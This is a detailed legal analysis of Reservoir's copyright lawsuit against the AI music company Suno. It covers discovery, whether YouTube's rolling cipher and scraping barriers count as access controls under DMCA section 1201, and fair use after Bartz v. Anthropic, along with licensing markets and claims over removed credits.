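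Source code is unlikely to be privileged the way a lawyer's email is, and the Missouri decision does not bind a judge in California. Still, judges can bar evidence as a penalty for misconduct, so it matters how Reservoir's lawyers got their information. Reading a public news article carries little risk. Downloading the stolen files would be riskier, partly because trade-secret law can apply to someone who knowingly acquires a stolen secret. Paying the hacker or asking for more files would be much worse. Nothing public suggests that Reservoir or its lawyers did either.

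It is unclear whether Suno has formally objected to the hacked material in any case. An objection could come up first in the Round Hill and Gerencia cases, which are older than Reservoir's and rely on the same article. The labels need the hacked material less, because Suno had already told them how it downloaded audio from YouTube.

Suno would gain little by keeping the article out of the case if Reservoir could get the same code properly. Objecting to the article would help Suno more against the allegations about Deezer and Genius, because Reservoir might need the article to reach discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

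### What Reservoir can ask for in discovery

Discovery could make the leak unnecessary. Reservoir can ask for the original code repository, including its change history, which should show who wrote each comment and when, and whether anyone changed it later. Suno will probably insist that Reservoir's experts read the code on a secure computer, which is common for source code.

The code is not the most useful thing to request, however. For "Ring of Fire", Reservoir would want:

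- an inventory of the audio files, with titles and original web addresses if Suno kept them
- download logs that show how and when Suno fetched each copy
- records of which datasets Suno used to train each model
- Bright Data's invoices and the settings of Suno's account

The first item could prove that Suno had the song, and the second could show whether it came from YouTube through a proxy. An invoice would prove that Suno was a customer but could not identify any songs. If Suno deleted its inventories, Reservoir could still fingerprint the audio, which Suno said in 2024 it had preserved.

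Reservoir can also ask Suno to admit, for each of the 1,050 works, that its training data included a recording. Suno would have to make a reasonable effort to find out before claiming not to know. Because Suno has already fingerprinted its whole collection once, it would have trouble arguing that the search was impossible.

The process should be shorter this time because Suno has already accepted a set of inspection rules and a fingerprinting procedure with the labels. Suno may object again to revealing other companies' music, but a search limited to Reservoir's songs would largely avoid that problem.

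The public may not see the results. The labels blacked out the number of audio files in Suno's collection when they filed their proposed complaint. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony urge court to reject Suno's bid* reports that Suno asked the court to keep the figure secret because competitors could use it. The leaked totals could therefore remain the most detailed public figures long after lawyers on both sides have seen better ones.

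Suno may also try to postpone discovery. On October 30, it asked Judge Saylor to pause the labels' second lawsuit until he rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Music Business Worldwide reports that the motions that would lead to that ruling are due by April 9, 2027. If Suno won a similar pause in California, Reservoir might have to wait until well into 2027 or later to find out whether "Ring of Fire" is in the data.

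## Whether Suno bypassed an access control

Finding "Ring of Fire" in Suno's data would prove that Suno copied the song, but to prove its second count, Reservoir must also show that Suno circumvented a technical measure that controlled access to the song. Several judges have let similar claims about YouTube proceed, but only to the evidence stage. The claim that Suno used Bright Data's proxies to get past other barriers is much less tested.

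### Access controls and copy controls

A password on a newspaper's website is an access control, because people without the password cannot read the articles. A copy control stops people who already have the work from copying it. For example, the buyer of an e-book may be able to read it but not copy it to a friend's tablet.

Section 1201 treats the two differently:

| | Access control | Copy control |
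|---|---|---|
| Bypassing it | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Supplying tools designed mainly to bypass it | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Reservoir accuses Suno of bypassing YouTube's rolling cipher, which violates section 1201 only if the cipher is an access control. If it is only a copy control, Suno did not violate the section by bypassing it, even if it did so deliberately and two million times. Reservoir could still sue over the resulting copies, but Suno could defend those as fair use.

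The two sides disagree about why Congress left this gap. In its *Appellee's Response to Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), the RIAA, the record labels' trade group, quotes a Senate report to argue that copyright law already prohibited infringing copies, so Congress saw no need to prohibit them twice. According to the RIAA, Suno and its competitor Udio believe Congress wanted to leave room for fair use.

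A measure counts as an access control if, in its ordinary operation, gaining access to the work requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" with the copyright owner's authority. It does not have to be hard to defeat. Circumvention means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority. Reservoir therefore has to prove both that a given barrier controlled access and that Suno circumvented it.

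### How the rolling cipher works

Every YouTube video has two addresses. The viewer sees the address of the page with the video player but not the address of the media file. The labels allege that the rolling cipher encrypts the media file's address.

The RIAA takes its description of the process from the complaint filed by Yout, a stream-ripping service that is suing the RIAA. YouTube sends the browser a small program. The browser runs it to work out a value called a signature and sends it back, and the video starts to play.

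In a much simplified example, YouTube might send the characters A7K2 with an instruction to reverse them. The browser would return 2K7A and receive the video. Later YouTube would change the instruction, and any outside program that still reversed the characters would fail. Viewers would notice nothing, because their browsers would follow the new instruction.

The labels allege that YT-DL and YT-DLP circumvent the cipher and download the file directly. A program could do this in at least two ways, and the difference may matter a great deal in court. It could follow YouTube's instruction, as a browser does, and then save the file, or it could find a route to the file that avoids the cipher.

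### Suno's argument and the labels' reply

Suno argues that the cipher controls only copying, because anyone can watch YouTube for free. It called YouTube "the paradigmatic online platform" for material that people can reach without circumventing anything.

Suno's main precedent is *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Lexmark's printers checked whether a toner cartridge came from Lexmark, and the company claimed this check controlled access to the printer's software. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software directly from its memory. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house with an unlocked front door. The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to the game World of Warcraft in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), so Suno has binding authority for the principle in California.

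The labels rely on another Ninth Circuit case, *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017). Film studios encrypted their DVDs and gave the decryption keys only to licensed makers of players. VidAngel bought discs, decrypted them with other software and copied the films. It argued that the encryption could not be an access control, since any buyer was allowed to watch the film. The court held that buyers had permission to decrypt a disc only in a licensed player, and that the same measure can control both access and copying.

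The labels treat YouTube's player like a licensed DVD player. YouTube lets people watch through the player, and Suno allegedly used something else.

The RIAA also argues from the wording of the statute that a stream is a performance of a work, while section 1201 protects access to the work itself, including the copy stored on YouTube's servers. Van der Sar (2025), in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*, sums this up as the difference between a right to watch a stream and a right to download the file.

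That argument is less convincing than the comparison with DVDs. YouTube's player fetches the media file in pieces, and a downloader can fetch the same pieces. If it does, the main difference is that it keeps them, which seems like copying.

*VidAngel* is harder for Suno to answer, because the studios' customers could watch the films too. Suno's best reply is probably that the studios gave their keys only to approved manufacturers, whereas YouTube sends its instructions to any browser that can run them. YouTube's instructions therefore do not obviously control access.

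### The Udio and Suno rulings

The first of the music rulings came in the labels' lawsuit against Udio, whose legal name is Uncharted Labs. On April 15, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the federal court in Manhattan refused to dismiss the labels' claim over Udio's alleged use of YT-DLP on YouTube.

In *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Hellerstein (2026) found it plausible that YouTube's measures regulate access and that Udio circumvented them. But he did not decide whether the cipher is legally an access control, because the complaint did not explain how it works in enough detail for him to classify it or say whether the difference from DVDs matters. Udio can raise the argument again once there is evidence.

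On August 18, Judge Saylor ruled in the labels' case against Suno. The labels wanted to add the circumvention claim to an existing complaint, and Suno argued that this would be futile. Judges assess futility by the same standard they apply to a motion to dismiss.

Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, examined Suno's argument in more detail than Judge Hellerstein had. He wrote that free access did not settle the matter, because the test under the statute is what process is ordinarily needed to gain access. If YouTube's own player has to go through the cipher, so does everyone who watches a video, whether they notice or not.

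He also rejected Suno's reading of *VidAngel*. He wrote that, on Suno's reasoning, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a licensed player with every disc. He saw no suggestion that the recordings were freely accessible another way, since the labels had described YouTube's player as the only authorised means of access.

The ruling is fairly favourable to the labels, but Judge Saylor left the two most important factual questions open. The complaint did not explain how YouTube's player works, so he inferred that it must decrypt the file's address. He also did not know whether YT-DL and YT-DLP use a key that YouTube issues, bypass the cipher completely or do something in between.

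The possible findings would lead to different results:

| What the evidence might show | Likely effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| YouTube's player needs the cipher, and Suno's tools bypassed it | Strong for Reservoir |
| YouTube's player needs the cipher, and Suno's tools solved it just as a browser does | Uncertain |
| YouTube also supplied the file by a route without the cipher | Strong for Suno, at least for the files it took that way |

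The middle row is the hardest to decide. *VidAngel* favours Reservoir because a downloader is not YouTube's player, but Suno could answer that it used the process YouTube gives to every visitor. The last row could cover only some songs, for example if YouTube applied the cipher only to some videos or devices in 2023 and 2024. Testing how YouTube works today would not settle whether it did.

Two days after this ruling, Judge Saylor refused to dismiss the same kind of claim in Tony Justice's proposed class action. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor denies Suno's motion to dismiss except to state law claim* describes him as following his earlier ruling that the alleged measures were access controls. The earlier ruling, however, held only that the labels' claim was plausible.

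The Justice case also helps Reservoir because the court has already allowed a claim of this kind from people who own compositions. Its plaintiffs hold copyrights in songs as well as recordings, as Loeb & Loeb note.

Even so, Suno's unlocked-door argument may be slightly stronger against a publisher, because a song might be available on a lyrics page or in a cover that anyone can download, even if a particular recording is available only through YouTube's player. Reservoir can reply that the barrier protects the particular file Suno took. Video creators suing OpenAI similarly argue that section 1201 protects access to a work "as embodied in a digital copy" (Ted Entertainment, 2026). Reservoir probably has the better argument, since showing a film on television does not remove the encryption from its DVD.

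### Rulings in Reservoir's own court

Neither Judge Hellerstein nor Judge Saylor can bind a judge in the Northern District of California. District judges there do not bind one another either, but three of them have let claims about YouTube proceed.

The clearest ruling on the cipher came in *Cordova v. Huneault*, a dispute over clips that a YouTube creator allegedly ripped for reaction videos. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) quotes Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi's finding that Cordova adequately alleged that measures including the rolling cipher control access to his videos.

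According to McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, the court also said it did not matter that the videos were open to the public. He sees the ruling as part of a trend in which the DMCA takes over from copyright law for public material. His concern is reasonable, because if a cipher counts as an access control on a file anyone can play, a website can turn ordinary downloading into a separate violation, even where fair use might excuse the copy.

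The next two rulings came in AI cases shortly before Reservoir sued. Ted Entertainment, which operates YouTube channels, had accused TikTok's owner, ByteDance, of scraping videos to train AI. ByteDance objected that the first complaint described only a copy control. Ted Entertainment then rewrote the complaint to allege five separate protective measures (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Video creator Ted Entertainment now alleges YouTube videos have not just 1*, 2026).

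On October 2, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss the revised case. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that she found it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections. A week later, Judge Richard Seeborg let creators proceed with a claim that Apple had scraped their YouTube videos, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026).

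Reservoir's cipher claim is therefore likely to survive a motion to dismiss in California. Even there, Suno can cite an April 2017 ruling, quoted in Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*, that the ban on circumvention doesn't cover technology that lets people reach a work but restricts copying. That is almost exactly Suno's position, but the ruling is less useful to Suno because the Ninth Circuit decided *VidAngel* four months later.

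A transfer to Massachusetts would free Suno from the Ninth Circuit's decisions, since the First Circuit, the appeals court there, has not interpreted the provision. But the transfer might not help Suno on this count, because Reservoir's case could go to Judge Saylor, who has already allowed the claim twice.

The measure must also operate with the copyright owner's authority, a hurdle in California that the labels' cases hardly address. In July 2026, a federal judge there dismissed Google's lawsuit against SerpApi, a company that scrapes its search results. According to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, Google had not plausibly alleged that the owners of the content in those results had given it that authority.

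Reservoir is in a better position because it owns or controls the songs. It could point to licences that allow YouTube to stream them and require YouTube to protect them. An amateur cover that somebody uploaded without asking Reservoir would be a harder case, because Reservoir might not have authorised the upload or any measure protecting it.

### The Yout appeal

The Second Circuit in New York may be the first appeals court to rule on YouTube's cipher, in a case brought by Yout, which runs a website for saving YouTube videos. Yout sued the RIAA in 2020 after the group had many links to Yout's site removed from Google's search results, and asked the court to declare its service lawful.

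Underhill (2022) dismissed Yout's case in *Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. Yout appealed, arguing that its software could not circumvent an access control because YouTube "employs no access controls". The Second Circuit heard the appeal on February 5, 2024, and one judge spoke of its "big stakes", according to Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc*.

Suno and Udio joined the argument in October 2025 with their *Brief for Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2025). They formally supported neither side but criticized the ruling against Yout. Yout told the court that the two companies "have it precisely right", according to Complete Music Update's *Stream-ripper Yout says Suno and Udio have criticism "precisely right" over ruling* (2025).

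The appeal was still pending when Complete Music Update (2026) reported on it in April, and news searches in early December found no later decision. The hearing was almost three years ago.

A Second Circuit decision in Yout's case would bind Judge Hellerstein in the Udio case but not a judge in California or Massachusetts. It would still carry weight there, because no other appeals court seems to have dealt with the cipher. How much it helped either side would depend on the reasoning. The RIAA's case relies heavily on Yout's own description of its software, which Yout says modifies part of the request a browser would send to YouTube. The Second Circuit could rule against Yout on that basis without deciding anything about a downloader that works differently.

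### Logins, paywalls and other barriers

The other half of Reservoir's circumvention count concerns the barriers that Suno allegedly bypassed with Bright Data's tools. These barriers work in different ways, and the case for calling them access controls is much stronger for some than for others.

**Logins.** A password is a standard example of an access control, and the RIAA lists it as one. Showing that Suno bypassed one is harder. Judge Saylor wrote that someone who uses an authorised process without permission has not circumvented it. He relied partly on *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), in which a company used someone else's password to enter a website. The New York court held that the company had avoided getting permission but had not bypassed the password system.

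On that reasoning, Suno could have opened ordinary Deezer accounts and had a program play songs through them without circumventing the login, though this might have broken Deezer's terms of service. Reservoir would have a better claim if Suno exploited a flaw in the login system, or if Deezer encrypted its audio and Suno decrypted it outside Deezer's player. A claim based on decryption would resemble *VidAngel* and would not depend on how Suno logged in. Reports on the leaked code do not describe Suno exploiting a login flaw or decrypting audio this way.

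Most paywalls are logins that also require payment, so the same reasoning applies to them. A scraper with a paid subscription uses access that its owner bought.

Reservoir's best authority on this question is *Reddit v. SerpApi*, from the federal court in Manhattan. Reddit accused SerpApi of scraping Reddit posts from Google's search results and accused the AI search company Perplexity of using SerpApi's tool. Google protects those results with SearchGuard, a system that uses CAPTCHAs and small programming tests to keep bots out. On July 31, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case proceed, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026).

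SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard could not control access because people can see the same results in a browser. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* explains that the judge rejected this argument and compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents.

This helps Reservoir answer the argument that YouTube is open to everyone, because a website can let people in and still control access by programs. The same reasoning could apply to a CAPTCHA on Genius, though Reservoir would have to show that Genius used one and that Suno's scraper got past it.

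The New York case involved the same SearchGuard system that Google had failed to defend in California less than two weeks earlier. But Reddit described specific limits in its licence on how Google could use its posts and a duty to protect them, while Google had said little more than that it held licences. Reservoir may therefore need to set out its licence terms with Deezer and Genius if it wants a California judge to follow the New York ruling.

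A rate limit on downloads from each internet address is less clearly an access control than a password requirement. A new visitor can download without entering a password or passing a test, and the site refuses requests only after that address has made too many. Suno can argue that such a limit regulates how much a visitor takes and does not require any "information, or a process or a treatment" to get in.

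Reservoir's best answer is that a rate limit can help a site tell bots from people, as SearchGuard did. But SearchGuard tested its visitors, and none of the rulings on YouTube or SearchGuard establishes that a rate limit by itself is an access control. Ted Entertainment's first complaint against ByteDance listed usage limits among YouTube's protections, so a California court may decide the question.

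If YouTube blocked an IP address that Suno was using and Suno switched to another, Reservoir could more easily argue that Suno had avoided a barrier and show that Suno knew it was unwelcome. In *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), a judge in the court hearing Reservoir's case let a computer-fraud claim proceed against a scraper that had used other addresses after Craigslist blocked it. That case supports Reservoir's general point about evasion, but it concerned a different statute with a different test. A block that stops one address but admits almost everyone else is not clearly an access control under section 1201.

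Robots.txt is unlikely to help Reservoir much, because the file asks bots to keep out but doesn't block them. The news publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of circumvention for ignoring the file, and *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) dismissed that claim on December 15, 2025. The judge compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", according to Barry Sookman, a lawyer who reproduces much of the decision.

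Ziff Davis tried again with more detail, alleging that reputable bots obey robots.txt automatically and that OpenAI had reconfigured its own bot to ignore it. The court rejected the new version too, three days after the first ruling. Robots.txt has no effect unless a bot's operator chooses to obey it, so the file does not itself control access. By the same reasoning, a claim based only on a website's terms of service would fail.

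### What the proxies add

A proxy changes where a request seems to come from, but it does not unscramble the address of a YouTube file. A request that needs a valid signature when Suno sends it directly still needs one when it goes through Bright Data.

So the proxies add little to the cipher claim. If Suno had downloaded one video with YT-DLP from its own office, Reservoir could make the same argument about the cipher as it could for two million videos downloaded through proxies. The proxies would help explain the scale of the downloading, but the legal dispute would still be about what YT-DLP did.

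*Reddit v. SerpApi* does not show that using proxies alone is circumvention. Reddit alleged that SerpApi got past a system that tested for bots by combining proxies with false browser information and other techniques that made a bot look like a person. Unless Reservoir identifies a similar test at YouTube, Deezer or Genius, it has shown only that Suno hid its IP address.

The ruling is more helpful on who is responsible. Judge Engelmayer found it plausible that Perplexity itself had circumvented SearchGuard, even though SerpApi supplied the tool, because Perplexity set the parameters and ran the searches. Suno's position would be similar if its programmers told Bright Data's software what to fetch. Reservoir would not need to sue Bright Data to claim that Suno itself had circumvented an access control. The comparison would be much weaker if Suno had bought a finished dataset instead of running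 a scraper.

The proxies could become more important if the cipher claim failed because a court accepted that the cipher only hinders copying. Reservoir could then argue that YouTube also tried to keep bots out and that Suno used Bright Data to get past those checks. Suno would find it harder to call bot detection a copy control, since it determines whether a program gets the file at all. Judge Engelmayer drew that distinction when he dismissed Reddit's separate claim under the copy-control part of section 1201, reasoning that SearchGuard blocks access to search results but does not control what people do with them afterwards.

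For now, the proxy claim is weaker than the cipher claim, which several judges have allowed in similar cases. The reported code does not show which checks, if any, the proxies helped Suno pass. Reservoir would need something like a download log from 2023 or 2024 in which YouTube stopped Suno's scraper with a bot check, then let it through when it returned under a different IP address.

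## What the collection method changes for fair use, removed credits and damages

A log like that would help Reservoir most on circumvention, the claim worth the least money of its three. If a judge struck the leaked code and the proxies from the complaint, Reservoir would still have Suno's admissions that it trained on nearly all the good-quality music on the open internet and that it took audio from YouTube with YT-DLP.

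### Fair use and *Bartz v. Anthropic*

A court deciding whether copying is fair use weighs four factors. The way Suno collected the songs could affect two of them:

| Factor | What the court asks | Does the collection method matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Did the copying serve a new purpose ("transformative" use), and was it commercial? | Yes, if the court treats downloading as a separate use from training |
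| Nature of the work | Is the work creative or mainly factual? | No, songs are creative wherever Suno got them |
| Amount taken | How much did the copier take, given its purpose? | Hardly, since Suno apparently took whole songs |
| Effect on the market | Does the copying harm sales or licensing of the work? | Yes, if a free copy replaced a paid one |

The best-known ruling on where training copies come from is *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Judge Alsup decided it in June 2025, a year after he dismissed X's first complaint against Bright Data. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million from pirate libraries. Fortune (2025) reports that the judge found the training to be fair use, calling it "quintessentially transformative", but sent Anthropic to trial over the pirated copies.

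Anthropic had kept those copies in a permanent library, including books it had decided not to train on. Judge Alsup treated building the library as a separate use that was not transformative. In his *Order on Fair Use*, he noted that Anthropic could have bought books from many places but chose not to. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

Judge Alsup also doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the copy at once and then deleted it. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court instead considered Meta's downloads from pirate libraries together with the training they were for, and ruled for Meta. Reservoir's judge could follow either approach.

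In August, Reservoir's lawyers relied on *Bartz* on behalf of Gerencia 360 Music, writing that Suno had engaged in "the exact same conduct" by keeping unlicensed copies indefinitely. That claim is too strong for the public evidence. The datasets in the leaked code look like training material, and 404 Media did not report a general library kept for other uses. Suno has also had to preserve its data since the labels sued in June 2024, so still having the files proves little.

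The labels' description of Suno's filtering suggests a better comparison. If Suno downloaded a recording of "Ring of Fire", rejected it as a duplicate but kept it, that copy would resemble the books Anthropic stored but did not plan to use.

Gerencia also quoted the Supreme Court's statement in *Harper & Row* (1985) that fair use presupposes good faith. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), however, the Court doubted that bad faith has any role in fair use. The proxies would matter a great deal if good faith were still a firm requirement, because hiding one's address looks like bad faith. As it is, Reservoir needs to connect the proxies to one of the four fair use factors, and it is not obvious which. Downloading a song through a proxy does Reservoir no more financial harm than downloading it directly.

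### Ripped streams and pirated books

A ripped stream is arguably much like a pirated book. Under its licences, YouTube pays for people to listen, but Suno kept the file. Suno could have bought most well-known songs as downloads, just as Anthropic could have bought books. On Judge Alsup's reasoning, training on the purchased copies might have been fair use.

The amount would have been small, though. At $1.29 a track, one recording of each of Reservoir's 1,050 songs would have cost about $1,350. The standard royalty for the composition was 12 cents per download in 2023, so the publishers and songwriters would have shared $126. Reservoir therefore has good reason to seek statutory damages or argue that it lost something worth more than the sales.

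Suno can point to real differences between its downloads from YouTube and Anthropic's and Meta's downloads from pirate libraries. YouTube has licences for much of its music and pays for it, while a pirate library has no right to hold its books. Somebody who plays "Ring of Fire" on YouTube has accessed it lawfully, and Judge Alsup criticised Anthropic for pirating works it could have bought or otherwise accessed lawfully. Anthropic and Meta also used BitTorrent, which normally uploads pieces of a file to other people during the download, while YT-DLP saves a copy for one user. Judge Chhabria thought it could matter whether a company's downloads had helped the pirate libraries, and Suno's downloads from YouTube did not help any pirates.

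Ripping a stream from YouTube seems milder than taking a book from a pirate library, unless a court finds that Suno broke an access control to get the stream. The US Copyright Office came close to addressing that situation in its May 2025 report on AI training. The Office thought that knowingly using pirated or illegally accessed works should count against fair use but not settle the question alone. If Reservoir wins on the cipher, that could therefore help it on fair use too.

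The leaked code could add most to Reservoir's argument about Deezer, because a song taken from a paid service without paying is closer to a pirated book. If the judge struck the code, Reservoir would lose its only public evidence that Suno had music from Deezer, but it would keep its whole argument about YouTube, which supplied far more of the music.

Reservoir's best argument against fair use may be market harm, which doesn't depend on how Suno collected the music. Judge Chhabria thought AI products could often harm the market for the works they were trained on by flooding it with competing works, but Meta won largely because the authors suing it offered almost no evidence of this. Suno's users make 7 million tracks a day, and Poseidon Wave Media, the company behind the duo The American Dollar, claims in its own lawsuit that Suno nearly eliminated its licensing revenue, according to Music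 Business Worldwide. Judge Alsup rejected this theory of harm in *Bartz*, so Reservoir would again be asking its judge to choose between the two judges' views.

### Later cases about lyrics

The next fair use ruling from Reservoir's court may come in a case about song lyrics. Concord and other publishers want Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed 499 lyrics by copying them in training and in Claude's answers. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) summarises Anthropic's reply that the lyrics were a tiny fraction of the public web text it had collected. Suno cannot make this argument about music, because it set out to collect music.

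Judge Lee heard arguments on Anthropic's fair use defence on October 21, 2026, the day Reservoir sued Suno. She appeared open to the defence and said "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the outputs at issue, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. Her remarks do not clearly favour either side.

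The publishers' second lawsuit against Anthropic is more directly about collection, because it accuses the company of torrenting books that contain lyrics. In November 2026, a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The dismissal probably has little bearing on claims about how Suno got its music.

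PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) describes the defendants' motions. Anthropic challenged the claims about Claude's outputs and removed credits, while Amodei, its chief executive, argued that he had not personally copied anything. Neither relied on fair use in these motions, and Anthropic did not ask the judge to dismiss the torrenting claim against the company. Unless the judge went beyond those requests, she did not decide whether the source of a copy matters.

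The Munich ruling against Suno does not settle the fair use question either. CMS reports that Suno argued that US fair use justified the training and that a German court had no jurisdiction. The court ruled under German law, which has no general fair use defence, so an American judge could use the case as an example of what Suno did but not as guidance on the four fair use factors.

### The market for training licences

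Reservoir's other argument about market harm relies on Suno's deals with Warner, BMG and Believe. If publishers can sell training licences, a company that copies without paying deprives them of the fee. The BMG deal may help Reservoir most, since BMG is a large publisher as well as a record company.

Suno's best reply is that this reasoning is circular. An owner can always say that it would have charged for the disputed use, but if training is fair use, nobody needs a licence for it. Judge Alsup and Judge Chhabria disagreed on other issues, but both refused to count lost training fees as market harm. The Copyright Office disagreed with them, saying that unlicensed training should be harder to defend where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, but its view does not bind courts.

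The Warner agreement has another weakness as evidence. AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings Inc v Suno Inc* notes that the agreement settled a lawsuit, and a company may pay to end a case that it expects to win. Federal evidence rules also limit the use of settlements to prove that a disputed claim is valid. Suno can add that it signed the deal in November 2025, long after its programmers apparently wrote the leaked code, so the deal does not necessarily show that a market existed in 2023.

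Gerencia's complaint lists a broader range of companies and organisations that seek permission for AI training, including ElevenLabs, Musical AI and the German royalty collector GEMA. Agreements that did not settle a dispute would be better evidence of a normal price.

The leaked code shows that one of Suno's largest datasets came from Pond5. In July 2023, Pond5's owner, Shutterstock, announced that it was licensing its music library, along with images and video, to OpenAI for training. So companies were already licensing some music for training at about the time Suno was collecting its own. But Pond5 sells stock tracks, and their prices are a poor guide to what Reservoir songs such as "Ring of Fire" would have cost to license.

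If the judge struck the code, Reservoir would lose the Pond5 comparison but very little other evidence on licensing, because the agreements with Warner, BMG and Believe are public.

### Circumvention after a fair use win

If Suno persuades a court that its training was fair use and that the downloads were part of it, Reservoir would lose its copying claim and most of the money it is seeking. The circumvention claim could still go ahead.

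Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, but section 1201(a) separately prohibits circumventing an access control, whether or not the copying that follows is legal. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether the circumvention must be connected to infringement. The Federal Circuit required a connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage-door openers. The Ninth Circuit refused to add that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard*, but left open whether fair use could ever be a defence to circumvention.

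A California judge would therefore have good authority to let the claim continue, though Suno could still raise the open question. In Massachusetts, Suno could ask for the stricter *Chamberlain* rule, which is another reason it might want to move the case.

Suno argues that the cipher controls copying, and in Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels’ Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025), it accuses the labels of conflating "accessing" songs with "copying" them. If a court agrees, the circumvention claim over the cipher fails, but Suno has then described the downloads as copying and needs fair use to excuse them. Suno has to win both arguments to escape liability for the YouTube downloads altogether.

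By itself, the claim would be worth much less, between $210,000 and $2.625 million if the court counted one violation per song. Reservoir would also lose its main basis for asking the court to order the model weights destroyed, because the court's usual power to order copies destroyed depends on infringement.

Striking the code and proxies would remove most of the allegations about Deezer and Genius from this claim but leave the cipher.

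### Removed credits

The third claim requires evidence about Suno's state of mind that the other two don't. Under the "double scienter" requirement of section 1202(b), Reservoir must prove that Suno removed the credits on purpose and that it knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that removing them would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement.

In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), the Ninth Circuit ruled against photographers who complained that software for property listings stripped the data attached to their pictures. They had no evidence that CoreLogic knew the missing data would make infringement more likely. Suno can make a similar argument if its scraper dropped credits as a side effect of saving audio.

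Reservoir's lawyers tried to meet these requirements in August. For Gerencia, they wrote that Bright Data's Scraping Browser displays pages without their headers and footers, that those parts often contain CMI, and that choosing to omit them is the same as choosing to remove CMI. Music Business Worldwide notes that Round Hill's complaint contains the same theory about headers and footers.

The theory is plausible for lyrics. A lyrics page may show the title and writers above the words and a copyright notice below them. If Suno's software kept only the words, someone may well have configured it that way.

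But the browser is probably not to blame. A browser has to load the whole page, and the program that then reads the page selects which parts to save. The lawyers may have misunderstood the term "headless browser", which means a browser with no visible window and is unrelated to the header of a web page.

The theory fits audio even less well. YouTube shows a song's title and other credits on the page around the player, while the media file holds the sound. Those credits probably qualify as CMI, which can include information shown alongside a work. Suno could reply that it removed nothing from the file and only failed to copy the text next to it. YT-DLP also uses the video's title as the file name by default, so an ordinary download would keep at least one piece of CMI.

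A similar theory has worked at an early stage in the court hearing Reservoir's case. In March 2025, Judge Lee dismissed Concord's CMI claim because the publishers had not alleged specifically enough that Anthropic removed credits on purpose, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). The publishers rewrote the claim to say that Anthropic had selected algorithms that removed CMI, and she let it proceed that October, as Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains.

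Gerencia's lawyers copied the idea, alleging that engineers chose a method that stripped credits when other methods would have kept them. They made the allegation "on information and belief" and cited no file from the leaked code to support it. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed another CMI claim over AI training with a chance to amend, so a judge may not accept a general allegation.

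The Ninth Circuit then rejected a related theory in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, five weeks before Reservoir sued. Programmers had complained that the coding tool Copilot reproduced their code without credits. Writing for the panel, Miller (2026) held that Copilot had created new works that never contained copyright management information (CMI), rather than removing it from an existing copy. The court did not decide whether CMI was removed during training, because the programmers had forfeited that argument.

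This is a serious problem for any claim that Suno's generated songs lack Reservoir's credits. It doesn't rule out a claim that Suno stripped credits from the files it collected, which is how Reservoir describes the removal. Suno will probably argue that the same reasoning applies to a download that never included the credits.

The names in the leaked code give Reservoir limited support. Suno called its largest dataset "ytm_tagged", which suggests that it attached or kept labels. These might be titles and performers, or descriptions such as "slow" and "country". If Suno had the two million artist records that Reservoir alleges, it saved performers' names, but a performer's name does not identify the songwriter or publisher. Suno also said in July that it had trained on music files and "related metadata".

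All this fits poorly with the theory that the scraper removed the credits. Reservoir could instead argue that Suno had the names and removed them before training, which would be better evidence of intent. Suno has come close to confirming part of this argument by saying that it does not use artist names as a category of training metadata.

Suno could argue, however, that it left artists' names out of training to make imitation harder. Gerencia's complaint says that Suno refuses a request naming the singer Reba McEntire but accepts a misspelling of her name. Suno may block names in requests for the same reason. If so, Reservoir would have trouble proving that Suno expected the omission to help infringement.

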